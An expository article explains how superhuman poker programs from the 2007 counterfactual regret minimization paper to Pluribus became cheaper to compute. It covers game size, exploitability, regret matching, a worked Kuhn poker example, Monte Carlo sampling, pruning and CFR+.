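# How superhuman poker programs became cheaper to compute, from counterfactual regret minimization to Pluribus

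## Why is poker expensive to compute, and how are cost and strength measured?

Computer poker is a branch of artificial intelligence research that develops programs to play poker, a family of card games where players bet on cards their opponents cannot see. Game theorists have used poker as a standard example of hidden information since the 1920s, and research groups have entered their programs in an Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006. In little more than a decade, the programs went from solving small simplified games to beating professionals. Libratus, which beat four specialists at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017, took about 25 million core hours of computation, where a core hour is one processor core running for one hour. Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019, and Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that its precomputed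 strategy took 12,400 core hours. Libratus's figure is about 2,000 times larger, but the two figures cover different kinds of work, so the ratio alone does not show how much the methods improved.

### The rules that matter

All of these programs play Texas hold'em. Two players start each hand with forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is twice as large. Four rounds of betting follow. The first, the preflop, comes after every player receives two private cards. The second, the flop, comes after the dealer turns up three board cards that everyone can use. The dealer adds a fourth board card before the third round, the turn, and a fifth before the last round, the river.

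On each turn, a player can fold, giving up the hand and any chips already bet; call, matching the largest bet so far; or raise, putting in more than anyone else has. Calling when there is nothing to match is known as a check. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot without showing any cards, which makes bluffing possible. Otherwise, the remaining players show their cards after the last round, and the best five-card hand made from a player's two private cards and the five board cards wins.

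In two-player limit hold'em, every bet has a fixed size, and each round allows at most four bets. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all they have left. In the two-player no-limit version that the competition adopted in 2010, the blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and each player starts a hand with a stack of 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), a test from a company that runs a poker-training platform, still uses these blinds and stacks. The six-player game that Pluribus played had the same blinds but stacks of 100 big blinds, according to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). In both no-limit versions, the stacks return to their starting size after every hand, so researchers can treat each hand as a separate sample.

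### How large the games are

Just after the deal in a two-player game, the opponent may hold any of 1,225 pairs of cards, and the player must act the same way whichever pair it is. These 1,225 situations form one information set, which is all the situations a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. With five opponents, the information set holds about $10^{15}$ possible deals. Researchers usually measure a poker game's size in information sets, or decision points, because a strategy needs separate instructions for each one.

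Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, produced the exact counts for the two-player games. Limit hold'em has $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ after merging hands that are strategically identical because they differ only in which suit is which. The competition's no-limit game has $6.4 \times 10^{161}$. (The figures people usually quote, $10^{13}$ and $10^{161}$, compare a merged count with an unmerged one. Merging the no-limit game brings it down to $2.8 \times 10^{160}$, so nothing much hangs on this.)

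No-limit hold'em is larger than limit hold'em entirely because of the betting, since both games use the same deck and the same deals. In limit hold'em only 6,378 different sequences of bets lead to a decision, while in the no-limit game there are about $10^{151}$. But such counts are a poor guide to how hard a game is to play well. The 2009 competition used blinds of 1 and 2 dollars with stacks of 400 dollars, a game with $1.4 \times 10^{48}$ information sets. The next year the blinds and stacks were both fifty times larger, and the count rose by more than a hundred orders of magnitude, even though the change mostly just let players bet 101 dollars instead of 100. Johanson doubts that a program benefits much from telling a 99-dollar bet from a 101-dollar one when the stack is 20,000 dollars, and most of the programs rely on this, working with a smaller version of the game that allows only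 some bet sizes.

Without such a shortcut, the no-limit game is too large to compute. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play algorithm behind most of these programs, normally stores two numbers for every legal action at every information set. Johanson calculated that this would take 523 terabytes of memory for limit hold'em, which is conceivable, but about $10^{138}$ yottabytes for the competition's no-limit game. A yottabyte is a trillion terabytes. Adding players makes the problem harder still, because the part of the game that follows any decision grows exponentially with the number of players.

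### Why a program cannot solve one position at a time

Chess is also far too large to solve, so chess programs search forward from the current position. This works because the best move in chess, unlike in poker, doesn't depend on how the game reached that position or what might have happened instead.

Brown and Sandholm point out that if a player bets in a given situation on the last betting round only with the best possible hand, opponents should fold to every bet. The strong hand then wins nothing beyond what is already in the pot. To win more with it, the player must sometimes make the same bet with a weak hand.

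How often a player should bluff can be calculated. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the player bets another 100 against one opponent, whose hand beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200, so it breaks even when exactly one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent does best by always folding if the player bluffs less often than that, and by always calling if the player bluffs more often. So the value of betting a strong hand depends on what the player would have done with other hands.

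The best strategy on the river, the last round, also depends on decisions made three rounds earlier, because a player who folds every weak hand in the first round has few left to bluff with. It can even depend on what the opponent could have earned in a part of the game that play did not reach. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call this the central challenge of such games.

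This is the second reason poker takes so much computation, and it would remain even if the game were much smaller. A poker program needs at least a rough strategy for the whole game, covering every hand it might hold, before the first card is dealt, because it cannot start from nothing when a position arises. This rough strategy is usually called a blueprint strategy.

### What counts as a good strategy

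A strategy gives, for every information set, a probability for each legal action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. If $u_i$ is the average winnings of player $i$, $\sigma_i^*$ is that player's strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's, the condition is that for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i'$

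$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

In a two-player game where one side's winnings are the other side's losses, an opponent who deviates from the equilibrium cannot gain by it, so the player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy cannot lose by it. If the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy at worst breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

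Real programs only approximate an equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far off they are. It is how much more a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Writing $BR(\sigma_i)$ for the opponent's best response, the strategy that wins the most against $\sigma_i$,

$$\text{exp}(\sigma_i) = u_i(\sigma^*) - u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i)).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of one stake per game, because an opponent can win every game by playing paper.

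With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer gives this protection. A player can deviate without gaining anything and still shift money from a second player to a third. Players may also choose different equilibria. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as an example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the places will probably not be evenly spaced, so the result will not be an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

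The same problem appears even in very small poker games. Three-player Kuhn poker has a four-card deck, one betting round, one-chip bets and only 48 information sets. Yet it has an infinite family of equilibria, with 21 free parameters according to *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018), and how well each equilibrium does depends heavily on what the other two players choose. Computing one exactly is also difficult. In *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) found equilibria of the full game in under 17 seconds, where an earlier version of the same approach had failed to finish in 24 hours. CFR scales to far larger games, but nobody has proved that it reaches an equilibrium with more than two players.

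The strongest programs all refine their strategy during play, which also risks making it more exploitable. In two-player games, some refinement methods provably never raise exploitability. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gave the first such result for more players, though it is conditional. It bounds how much a given refinement can increase the most that any single player could gain by deviating, so a program can reject refinements that might do harm. In the paper's tests on three-player Kuhn poker, refining without this check increased that gain beyond a small tolerance 80% of the time. The rate was 12% on three-player Leduc poker, a somewhat larger toy game.

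Pluribus had no such check. Brown and Sandholm's goal for six-player poker was to beat elite professionals consistently, rather than to find an equilibrium. That seems reasonable given the theory, but it means the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results in play.

### Measuring strength

The usual unit of playing strength is the mbb/game, a thousandth of a big blind won per hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, 50 mbb/game is 5 chips a hand. Poker players tend to count big blinds per hundred hands, and one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb/game. DeepStack is a program that played professionals in late 2016. According to *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, someone who folds every hand of the two-player game loses 750 mbb/game, while a professional should aim to win at least 50. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* gives about the same winning rate for strong professionals today.

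Margins of that size are hard to detect because luck affects the results much more. One professional played 3,000 hands against DeepStack, and the raw result had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 575 mbb/game, more than ten times the margin. A statistical correction called AIVAT, which removes some of the luck using the known odds of the cards and the program's own action probabilities, narrowed the interval to plus or minus 119. In the Pluribus matches, AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of about nine, so the same precision required roughly a ninth as many hands.

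Even a long match can leave it uncertain which side is stronger. In 2015 Claudico, an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four human specialists. The hands were played in pairs with the cards reversed, to cancel out some of the luck. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) reports that the humans won by about 92 mbb/game, which was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

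Researchers also state exploitability in mbb/game, but it measures something different from a win rate. Slumbot and Act1, two programs from the 2016 competition, played each other to a statistical tie, but a test that searches for weaknesses found Act1 less exploitable by 1,300 mbb/game. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for limit hold'em, but no-limit is too large, and tests like this one give only a lower bound. A program that beats another program, or beats people, may still have large weaknesses that its opponents did not find.

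### Measuring cost

Core hours are the number of cores multiplied by the hours they run. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on 64 cores, or 12,288 core hours, which is close to the reported 12,400. Claudico's took "several months" on 961 cores, or about 700,000 core hours per month. Core hours are a crude measure because they count old and new cores equally and leave out memory and graphics processors.

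A larger difficulty is deciding which computation to count. Computation before play produces the blueprint or anything else the program prepares in advance, and the amount does not depend on how many hands the program then plays. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours cover only this kind. Computation during play recurs with every hand and determines what hardware the program needs while playing. Researchers also use computation for experiments, such as trials of different settings and test matches against older programs, none of which becomes part of the finished player. Brown and Sandholm judged it too expensive to measure the separate effect of each new technique in Pluribus, so they gave estimates where they could.

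Programs can also shift computation from before the match to during play. The program that solved limit hold'em computed its whole strategy in advance and only has to look up its moves. Claudico computed its play for the last betting round during the game, and Libratus generally did so from the third round onwards. A blueprint can take less computation because the program does more during play, in which case comparing blueprints alone would exaggerate the reduction. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that, on the nights between sessions of its 20-day match, Libratus also computed responses to bet sizes its opponents had been using and added them to the blueprint. This computation took place during the match but became part of the precomputed strategy, so anyone measuring the two separately has to decide where to count it.

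The table lists the main programs, including Modicum, which used the form of search in *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* that needs less computation. The years are when the programs played professionals, except for Modicum and the limit solution, which are listed by year of publication.

| Program | Game | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em solution (Cepheus) | Two-player limit | 2015 |
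| Claudico | Two-player no-limit | 2015 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 2016 |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 2017 |
| Modicum | Two-player no-limit | 2018 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 2019 |

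## How does counterfactual regret minimization work?

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program using CFR starts by playing at random for every player. After each pass through the game, it shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better.

### Regret matching at a single decision

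The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than what the player did, if everyone else had acted the same. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a game. A player who chooses rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have tied, so the regret for paper is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, so the regret for scissors is 2.

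Regret matching, a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, turns these numbers into a strategy for the next game. It adds up each action's regret over all the games so far, replaces negative totals with zero, and gives each action a probability proportional to its total. (If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.) In the next game, the player therefore chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player chooses scissors and the opponent chooses rock. This adds 1 to the total for rock and 2 to the total for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

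An opponent who knew the rule could do the same calculations to find and exploit any bias. This matters less when one program plays both sides, because it keeps the average of all the strategies it has used rather than the latest one.

Regret matching also comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does. Let $r^t(a)$ be the regret for action $a$ in game $t$, measured against the average payoff of the player's mixture of actions. Let $R^T(a)$ be the total after $T$ games, $R^T_+(a)$ the same total with negative values replaced by zero, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\Delta$ the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. Then

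$$\max_a R^T(a) \le \Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}.$$

The proof follows the sum of the squared positive totals from one game to the next:

$$\sum_a R^{T}_+(a)^2 \le \sum_a R^{T-1}_+(a)^2 + 2\sum_a R^{T-1}_+(a)\,r^T(a) + \sum_a r^T(a)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the player chose each action with probability proportional to $R^{T-1}_+(a)$, which makes the term proportional to the average gap between an action's payoff and the mixture's average payoff. The last term is at most $|A|\Delta^2$, so after $T$ games the sum of squares is at most $|A|\Delta^2T$. No action's total regret can exceed the square root of that sum, which is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$. Total regret therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, and the average regret per game falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

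### From one decision to a whole game

In principle, a program could apply regret matching to poker by treating each complete plan for the game as one action, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. A player with six information sets and two actions at each has 64 plans.

CFR instead runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. For this it needs a payoff for each action in the middle of a game, when the result still depends on hidden cards and later decisions. Zinkevich and colleagues' solution was the counterfactual value. For player $i$ at information set $I$, when everyone follows the strategies $\sigma$, it is

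$$v_i(I,\sigma)=\sum_{z\in Z_I}\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])\;\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)\;u_i(z).$$

Here $Z_I$ is the set of endings of the game that pass through $I$, $z[I]$ is the situation in $I$ on the way to the ending $z$, and $u_i(z)$ is the player's payoff at that ending. The factor $\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)$ is the probability of getting from that situation to that ending. The factor $\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])$ is the probability that chance and the other players bring the game to that situation, assuming that player $i$ does everything possible to get there. The value is called counterfactual because of this assumption. If the formula included the player's own probability of getting there, a player who had stopped visiting part of the game would learn nothing more about it, even if the opponents' play changed enough to make it worth visiting.

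The instantaneous regret for action $a$ on pass $t$ compares always taking $a$ at $I$ with following the current strategy there:

$$r^t(I,a)=v_i(I,\sigma^t_{I\to a})-v_i(I,\sigma^t).$$

The cumulative regret is the sum over all passes so far, $R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t(I,a)$, and regret matching sets the strategy for the next pass:

$$\sigma_i^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{R^T_+(I,a)}{\sum_{b}R^T_+(I,b)}.$$

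When every total is zero or negative, the program again gives all actions the same probability. (Zinkevich and colleagues divide the cumulative regret by $T$, which leaves these probabilities unchanged.)

CFR's output is the average strategy,

$$\bar\sigma_i^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)},$$

where $\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)$ is the probability that the player's own choices lead to $I$ on pass $t$. This average counts a pass more heavily at decisions the player was likely to reach on that pass. Neller and Lanctot say that the most common misunderstanding about CFR is that the final strategy converges to an equilibrium, when in fact only the average does.

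For each action, CFR stores the cumulative regret and a running sum used to compute the average strategy. On each pass, the program works down the tree of possible games, multiplying probabilities as it goes, then carries the payoffs back up to update the regrets.

### The first passes of Kuhn poker

The original two-player version of Kuhn poker is small enough to follow by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Player 1 can check or bet one chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet one chip, and player 1 must call or fold if player 2 bets. If player 1 bets, player 2 must call or fold. A player who folds loses one chip. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip if there was no bet and two chips if there was.

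On the first pass, both players choose every action half the time. Suppose player 1 has the king. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time, which wins 1, and calls half the time, which wins 2, for an average of 1.5. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks half the time, and the king wins 1. The other half of the time player 2 bets, and player 1 then folds or calls at random, for an average of 0.5. So checking is worth 0.75. The current mixture of the two is worth 1.125, so the regret for betting is 0.375. Player 1 gets the king in one deal out of three, which reduces the regret to 0.125 after weighting. The same calculation for the other cards gives:

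| Player 1's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Regret for betting | Regret after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Queen | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Jack | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The jack can never win a showdown, but betting with it loses less than checking, because a random opponent folds half the time. So the program starts to bluff without any instruction, but it bluffs far too much. The regret for checking is negative with every card, so player 1 always bets on the second pass.

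Player 2 also changes strategy after the first pass. When player 1 bets, player 2 now calls with the king or queen and folds the jack. When player 1 checks, player 2 bets with any card.

On the second pass, betting with the jack loses 2, because player 2 must have the queen or king and calls with either. Checking and then folding loses only 1. The regret for checking is therefore 1, or 1/3 after weighting. This brings the total regret to 0.208 for checking and 0.125 for betting. Player 1 bluffs with the jack only 37.5% of the time on the third pass, and never on the fourth. Player 1 also starts to check the king sometimes, because player 2 now bets after every check.

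Player 1 never checks on the second pass, so player 2's decisions after a check have a weight of zero and their regrets do not change. The program still updates player 1's decision after checking and facing a bet, even though player 1 never gets there, because the weight for that decision leaves out player 1's own choices.

The swings continue. Once player 1 stops bluffing, player 2 loses by calling with the queen, so the regret for folding it builds up. When player 2 folds the queen often enough, bluffing with the jack becomes profitable again. The average strategy changes more slowly. Player 1's average rate of betting with the jack is 50% after one pass, then 75%, 62.5% and about 47%. The first, random pass also keeps affecting the regrets, and Brown and Sandholm note that in the original form of CFR its influence fades only in proportion to $1/T$.

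Kuhn poker's equilibria have been known since 1950. Player 1 bets with the jack with some probability $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, bets with the king with probability $3\alpha$, and always checks the queen. If player 2 bets after player 1 checks, player 1 calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Player 2 always bets or calls with the king, calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, and bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a check. Otherwise player 2 checks or folds. Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in every equilibrium.

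When player 2 has the queen, a quarter of player 1's bets are bluffs. Calling risks one chip to win three, so at that rate player 2 does equally well by calling or folding. Player 1 gains nothing by betting the queen, because player 2 folds the jack and calls with the king. Player 1 wins one chip in the first case and loses two in the second.

### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

The argument that this works in general has two parts. Let $R_i^T$ be the player's regret over the whole game, meaning the total that the best single fixed strategy would have gained over the strategies the player actually used, with the opponents' play unchanged. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

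$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{I}\max_a R^T_+(I,a)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta_i\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $|\mathcal I_i|$ is the number of the player's information sets, $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the player's highest and lowest payoffs.

The first inequality comes from working backwards from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, the most the player could have gained is the regret at that information set. One decision earlier, a better plan can choose a different action, which gains at most the regret at that information set, and can play better at the later decisions this leads to, which gains at most the sum of the regrets there. Repeating this back to the start of the game gives the sum over all information sets. Only positive regrets count, so including decisions that the better plan would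 never reach cannot make the total too small. The second inequality applies the regret-matching bound at each information set.

The proof assumes that players never forget anything they have seen or done. Some simplified versions of poker break this assumption to save memory.

The second part of the argument connects low regret to equilibrium. Suppose both players have an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The best fixed strategy for player 1 would then have earned at most $\varepsilon$ per pass more than player 1 actually earned. Facing all of player 2's past strategies in turn gives the same average payoff as facing player 2's average strategy, so this also limits how much anyone can win against that average. The same holds with the players reversed. When the two limits are added together, the players' actual earnings cancel, because one player's winnings are the other's losses:

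$$\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\le 2\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. So if both players' regret falls towards zero, the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

The bound falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the error may take four times as many passes, and cutting it to a tenth may take a hundred times as many. CFR usually does better than this worst case. In Zinkevich and colleagues' largest run, ten times as many passes reduced exploitability nearly sixfold, compared with about threefold at the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate.

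The bound is also very loose. For the same run, it is tens of thousands of bets per hand, although a player can lose at most 24 bets in a hand. Zinkevich and colleagues report a tighter bound for poker that does not depend on how finely the cards are grouped. But the theorem is mainly useful for showing that CFR converges, and researchers have to measure how many passes a particular game needs.

### What it saves over linear programming

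Before CFR, the standard way to solve such games was linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear function subject to linear constraints. It gives an exact equilibrium for a two-player zero-sum game. But the linear program must include the payoff for every pair of action sequences, one for each player, that can end the game together, so its size grows with the number of game states. CFR's memory use grows only with the number of information sets, because CFR can compute payoffs from the rules as it runs.

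Storing numbers for each information set instead of each state saves a lot of memory in poker, because one information set covers every hand the opponent might hold. The largest game in the 2007 paper had $1.65\times10^{12}$ states but only $5.73\times10^{7}$ information sets, about 29,000 states per set. With at most three actions per information set and two stored numbers per action, CFR needs fewer than 350 million numbers, which fit in under 3 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The payoff table for linear programming, written out in full, would have on the order of a trillion entries.

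Each step of CFR is also simpler than a step of the usual solvers for large linear programs, which have to solve a big system of equations every time. A CFR pass only adds and multiplies, and it updates each information set separately. An earlier regret-based method, Geoffrey Gordon's Lagrangian Hedging, had similar guarantees but needed an optimization that took a lot of computation on every pass.

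CFR gives only an approximate equilibrium. This hardly matters in poker, where researchers already had to simplify the game before they could solve it, and an exact solution to a simpler version may be less useful than an approximate solution to a more detailed one.

### What the 2007 experiments found

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit hold'em. They kept all of the betting but sorted hands into five, six, eight or ten groups of similar strength per betting round. More groups made the game larger and closer to real poker. The exploitability figures below are for these simplified games, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. This unit is the same as mbb/game because the small bet equals the big blind in limit hold'em.

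| Groups per round | Game states | Passes | Hours | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1,646 billion | 2 billion | 326 (four processors) | 2.2 |

The largest run took just under 14 days, or about 1,300 core hours if each processor counts as one core. Linear programming had previously handled games with around $10^7$ states, and the best iterative methods had recently reached $10^{10}$. CFR handled games 100 times larger than that.

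Some of this improvement came from sampling deals rather than from the regret calculation. On each pass, the program dealt one random set of cards instead of covering every possible deal, so it had only 18,496 states to visit. In two billion passes, it visited about as many states as in 22 complete passes through the game. With sampling, the number of passes needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, while the time per pass hardly changed.

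The researchers had the strategies play full limit hold'em, and the larger simplified games consistently produced stronger players. The ten-group strategy beat the eight-group one by 6 mbb/game, the six-group one by 14 and the five-group one by 20. It also beat two older programs, S2298 by 36 and PsOpti4 by 55. PsOpti4 was the stronger half of Hyperborean, which won the 2006 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Most of these matches ran to 5 million hands, enough to detect a difference of 2 mbb/game. The PsOpti4 matches were shorter, so only differences of about 20 or more could be detected.

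Comparing the five-group strategy with S2298 gives a rough idea of how much CFR helped, apart from the size of the game. S2298 used a slightly smaller simplified game, and the five-group strategy beat it by 17 mbb/game. But S2298's game also allowed only three bets per round rather than four, so the margin can't be attributed to CFR alone.

The eight-group strategy also played the four programs from one event of the 2006 competition. It beat Hyperborean by 106 mbb/game, BluffBot by 170, Teddy by 517 and Monash by 746, which is about what Monash would have lost by folding every hand. It won by an average of 385, while S2298 averaged 336 against the same opponents.

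None of these matches involved people. The low exploitability figures apply only to opponents restricted to the same simplified game, so a player who could distinguish hands the program treated as identical might have won much more.

### More than two players

With more than two players, regret still falls at every information set, but low regret no longer implies that the average strategies are close to an equilibrium. That implication relied on there being two players, with one winning exactly what the other loses.

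It can fail in a small three-player game. Players 1 and 2 each choose left or right at the same time, and player 1 can also stay out. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match, loses 2 if they differ, and gets 0 for staying out. Player 2 always gets 0. Player 3 makes no decisions but pays player 1's winnings and collects player 1's losses, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose that players 1 and 2 alternate between both choosing left and both choosing right. Player 1 wins every time and has no regret, since always choosing left would have lost 0.5 per game on average. But each player's average strategy is to choose left or right with equal probability. Averaging the strategies separately removes the coordination between the players, so if they choose independently, their choices match only half the time and player 1 loses 0.5 per game on average. Player 1 would do better to stay out, so the average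 strategies are not an equilibrium.

In three-player Kuhn poker, CFR came within about 0.002 antes per hand of an equilibrium after 100 million passes, but by 2014 researchers had found nothing comparably close for three-player Leduc poker.

Brown and Sandholm explain that a guarantee about regret still holds in any finite game: the program's average performance over its passes eventually matches that of the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. This guarantee covers performance against the strategies the program met during self-play, so it gives little indication of how the resulting strategy will do against people who play differently.

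If the opponents' play leads to a decision often enough during self-play, CFR also learns to avoid strictly dominated actions there, meaning those that do worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. Once those are ruled out, it also avoids any actions that become dominated as a result. Such actions are hard to identify in hold'em, beyond obvious mistakes like folding the best possible hand, so it's unclear how much this explains CFR's success with six players.

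## How did sampling, discounting and pruning make it faster?

CFR's running time is the number of passes multiplied by the time each pass takes. Sampling and pruning shorten each pass by visiting less of the game. CFR+ and the later discounted variants reach the same exploitability in fewer passes. Some of these changes interfere with each other, so their savings don't simply multiply.

### Sampling part of the game

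Zinkevich and colleagues' 2007 program already dealt one random set of cards per pass instead of covering every deal. In 2009 Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended this idea to the players' actions and called the resulting family of methods Monte Carlo CFR. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, describe external sampling as the most popular form. It samples everything that one player does not control:

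1. The program deals one set of cards and picks one player, the traverser, whose regrets it will update.
2. At each of the opponent's decisions, it picks one action at random, using the opponent's current probabilities, and follows only that action.
3. At each of the traverser's decisions, it tries every action, including those the traverser currently never chooses, and follows each one to the end of the hand.
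4. Working back up, it averages the results of the traverser's actions using the traverser's current probabilities. It adds the difference between each action's result and this average to the action's regret, then passes the average up to the decision before.
5. The players swap roles for the next hand.

The counterfactual value in ordinary CFR weights each situation by the probability that chance and the opponent bring the game there. External sampling visits each situation with exactly that probability, so it can leave the weight out. If $Q$ is the set of endings that the program visits in one hand, the sampled value is

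$$\tilde v_i(I,\sigma)=\sum_{z\in Z_I\cap Q}\pi_i^{\sigma}(z[I],z)\,u_i(z),$$

where $\pi_i^{\sigma}(z[I],z)$ includes only the traverser's own choices after $I$. Its average over many hands equals the exact value $v_i(I,\sigma)$.

The regret estimated from a single hand can be far from that average. On the first pass of Kuhn poker, when everyone plays at random, the exact regret for betting the king is 0.375 before weighting. With external sampling, betting wins 1 if the opponent's sampled response is to fold and 2 if it is to call. Checking is worth 1 if the opponent checks and 0.5 if the opponent bets, because player 1 then tries both calling and folding. The sampled regret for betting is therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, all equally likely. These values average 0.375, but their standard deviation is 0.28, so it would take about 56 such hands to reduce the typical error of their average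 to a tenth of the exact regret.

Each sampled hand in Kuhn poker visits two or three of the game's 30 endings, so 56 samples would take more computation than a full pass, and sampling isn't worthwhile. Sampling helps in no-limit hold'em, where nobody can complete even one full pass. It also lets the program improve its strategy after every hand, and since regrets are running totals, the errors from different hands partly cancel. Brown and Sandholm, describing Libratus, note that average regret still approaches zero with high probability.

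### Skipping bad actions

External sampling still tries every one of the traverser's actions, even those that have lost heavily for thousands of passes, and much of this work is unnecessary. An action with a negative regret total gets zero probability as long as some other action's total is positive. One pass can raise the total by at most $\Delta$, the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, so an action at $-1{,}000\Delta$ can't be used again within the next 1,000 passes. Until it is, the player never takes that action, so the player's choices after it can't affect the opponent.

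Libratus used a looser, random version of this rule. As it worked through a hand, it usually, but not always, skipped actions with very negative regret. Brown and Sandholm credit this with a threefold speed-up, which let them solve a larger simplified game. In some other games, this kind of pruning has cut both computation and memory by more than a factor of ten.

Skipping also improved the strategy. Libratus grouped similar hands and used one strategy for all the situations in a group. Some of those situations arise only after mistakes that a good player would never make, but updating them still shifted the shared strategy to fit them. Once the program skipped those mistakes, the shared strategy could fit the situations that do occur in play.

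### CFR+

Oskari Tammelin published CFR+ in 2014. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) lists four differences between CFR+ and the usual form of CFR. CFR+ does not sample, resets negative regret totals to zero after every pass, updates the players in turn rather than simultaneously, and gives later passes more weight in the average strategy.

They consider the reset the most important of these. In place of each action's cumulative regret, CFR+ stores

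$$Q^t=\max(Q^{t-1}+r^t,\;0),$$

where $r^t$ is the action's regret on pass $t$.

Suppose an action loses one chip relative to the current strategy on each of 100 passes, and then the opponent changes strategy so that the action gains one chip per pass. Under ordinary regret matching, the action's total regret is $-100$ when the opponent changes, and the player needs another 100 passes before using it. With the reset, the total is zero at that point, so the player starts using the action after one good pass.

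Tammelin and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Instead of the best single action in hindsight, they compared the player with an alternative that may switch actions up to $k-1$ times, dividing the $T$ passes into $k$ blocks. Since the stored total never starts a block below zero, and rises by at least the action's regret on every pass, the regret within a block cannot exceed the total at the end of it. That total is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|T}$, as in ordinary regret matching, so the regret over all the blocks is at most

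$$k\,\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}.$$

Ordinary regret matching has no comparable guarantee. Its regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even when the alternative switches only once.

Because the players update in turn, player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just produced rather than the one from the previous pass. The weighted average counts pass $t$ in proportion to $t$, so the last 29% of the passes carry half the weight. This linear weighting speeds up CFR+, but it makes the results worse when applied on its own to ordinary CFR's average strategy.

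Tammelin and colleagues compared the two algorithms on matching pennies, a game with two choices per player, using uneven payoffs, and on ten random games with 1,000 choices per player. These are the numbers of passes each needed:

| Game | Target exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | $10^{-3}$ | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games | $10^{-3}$ | 510 | 83 |
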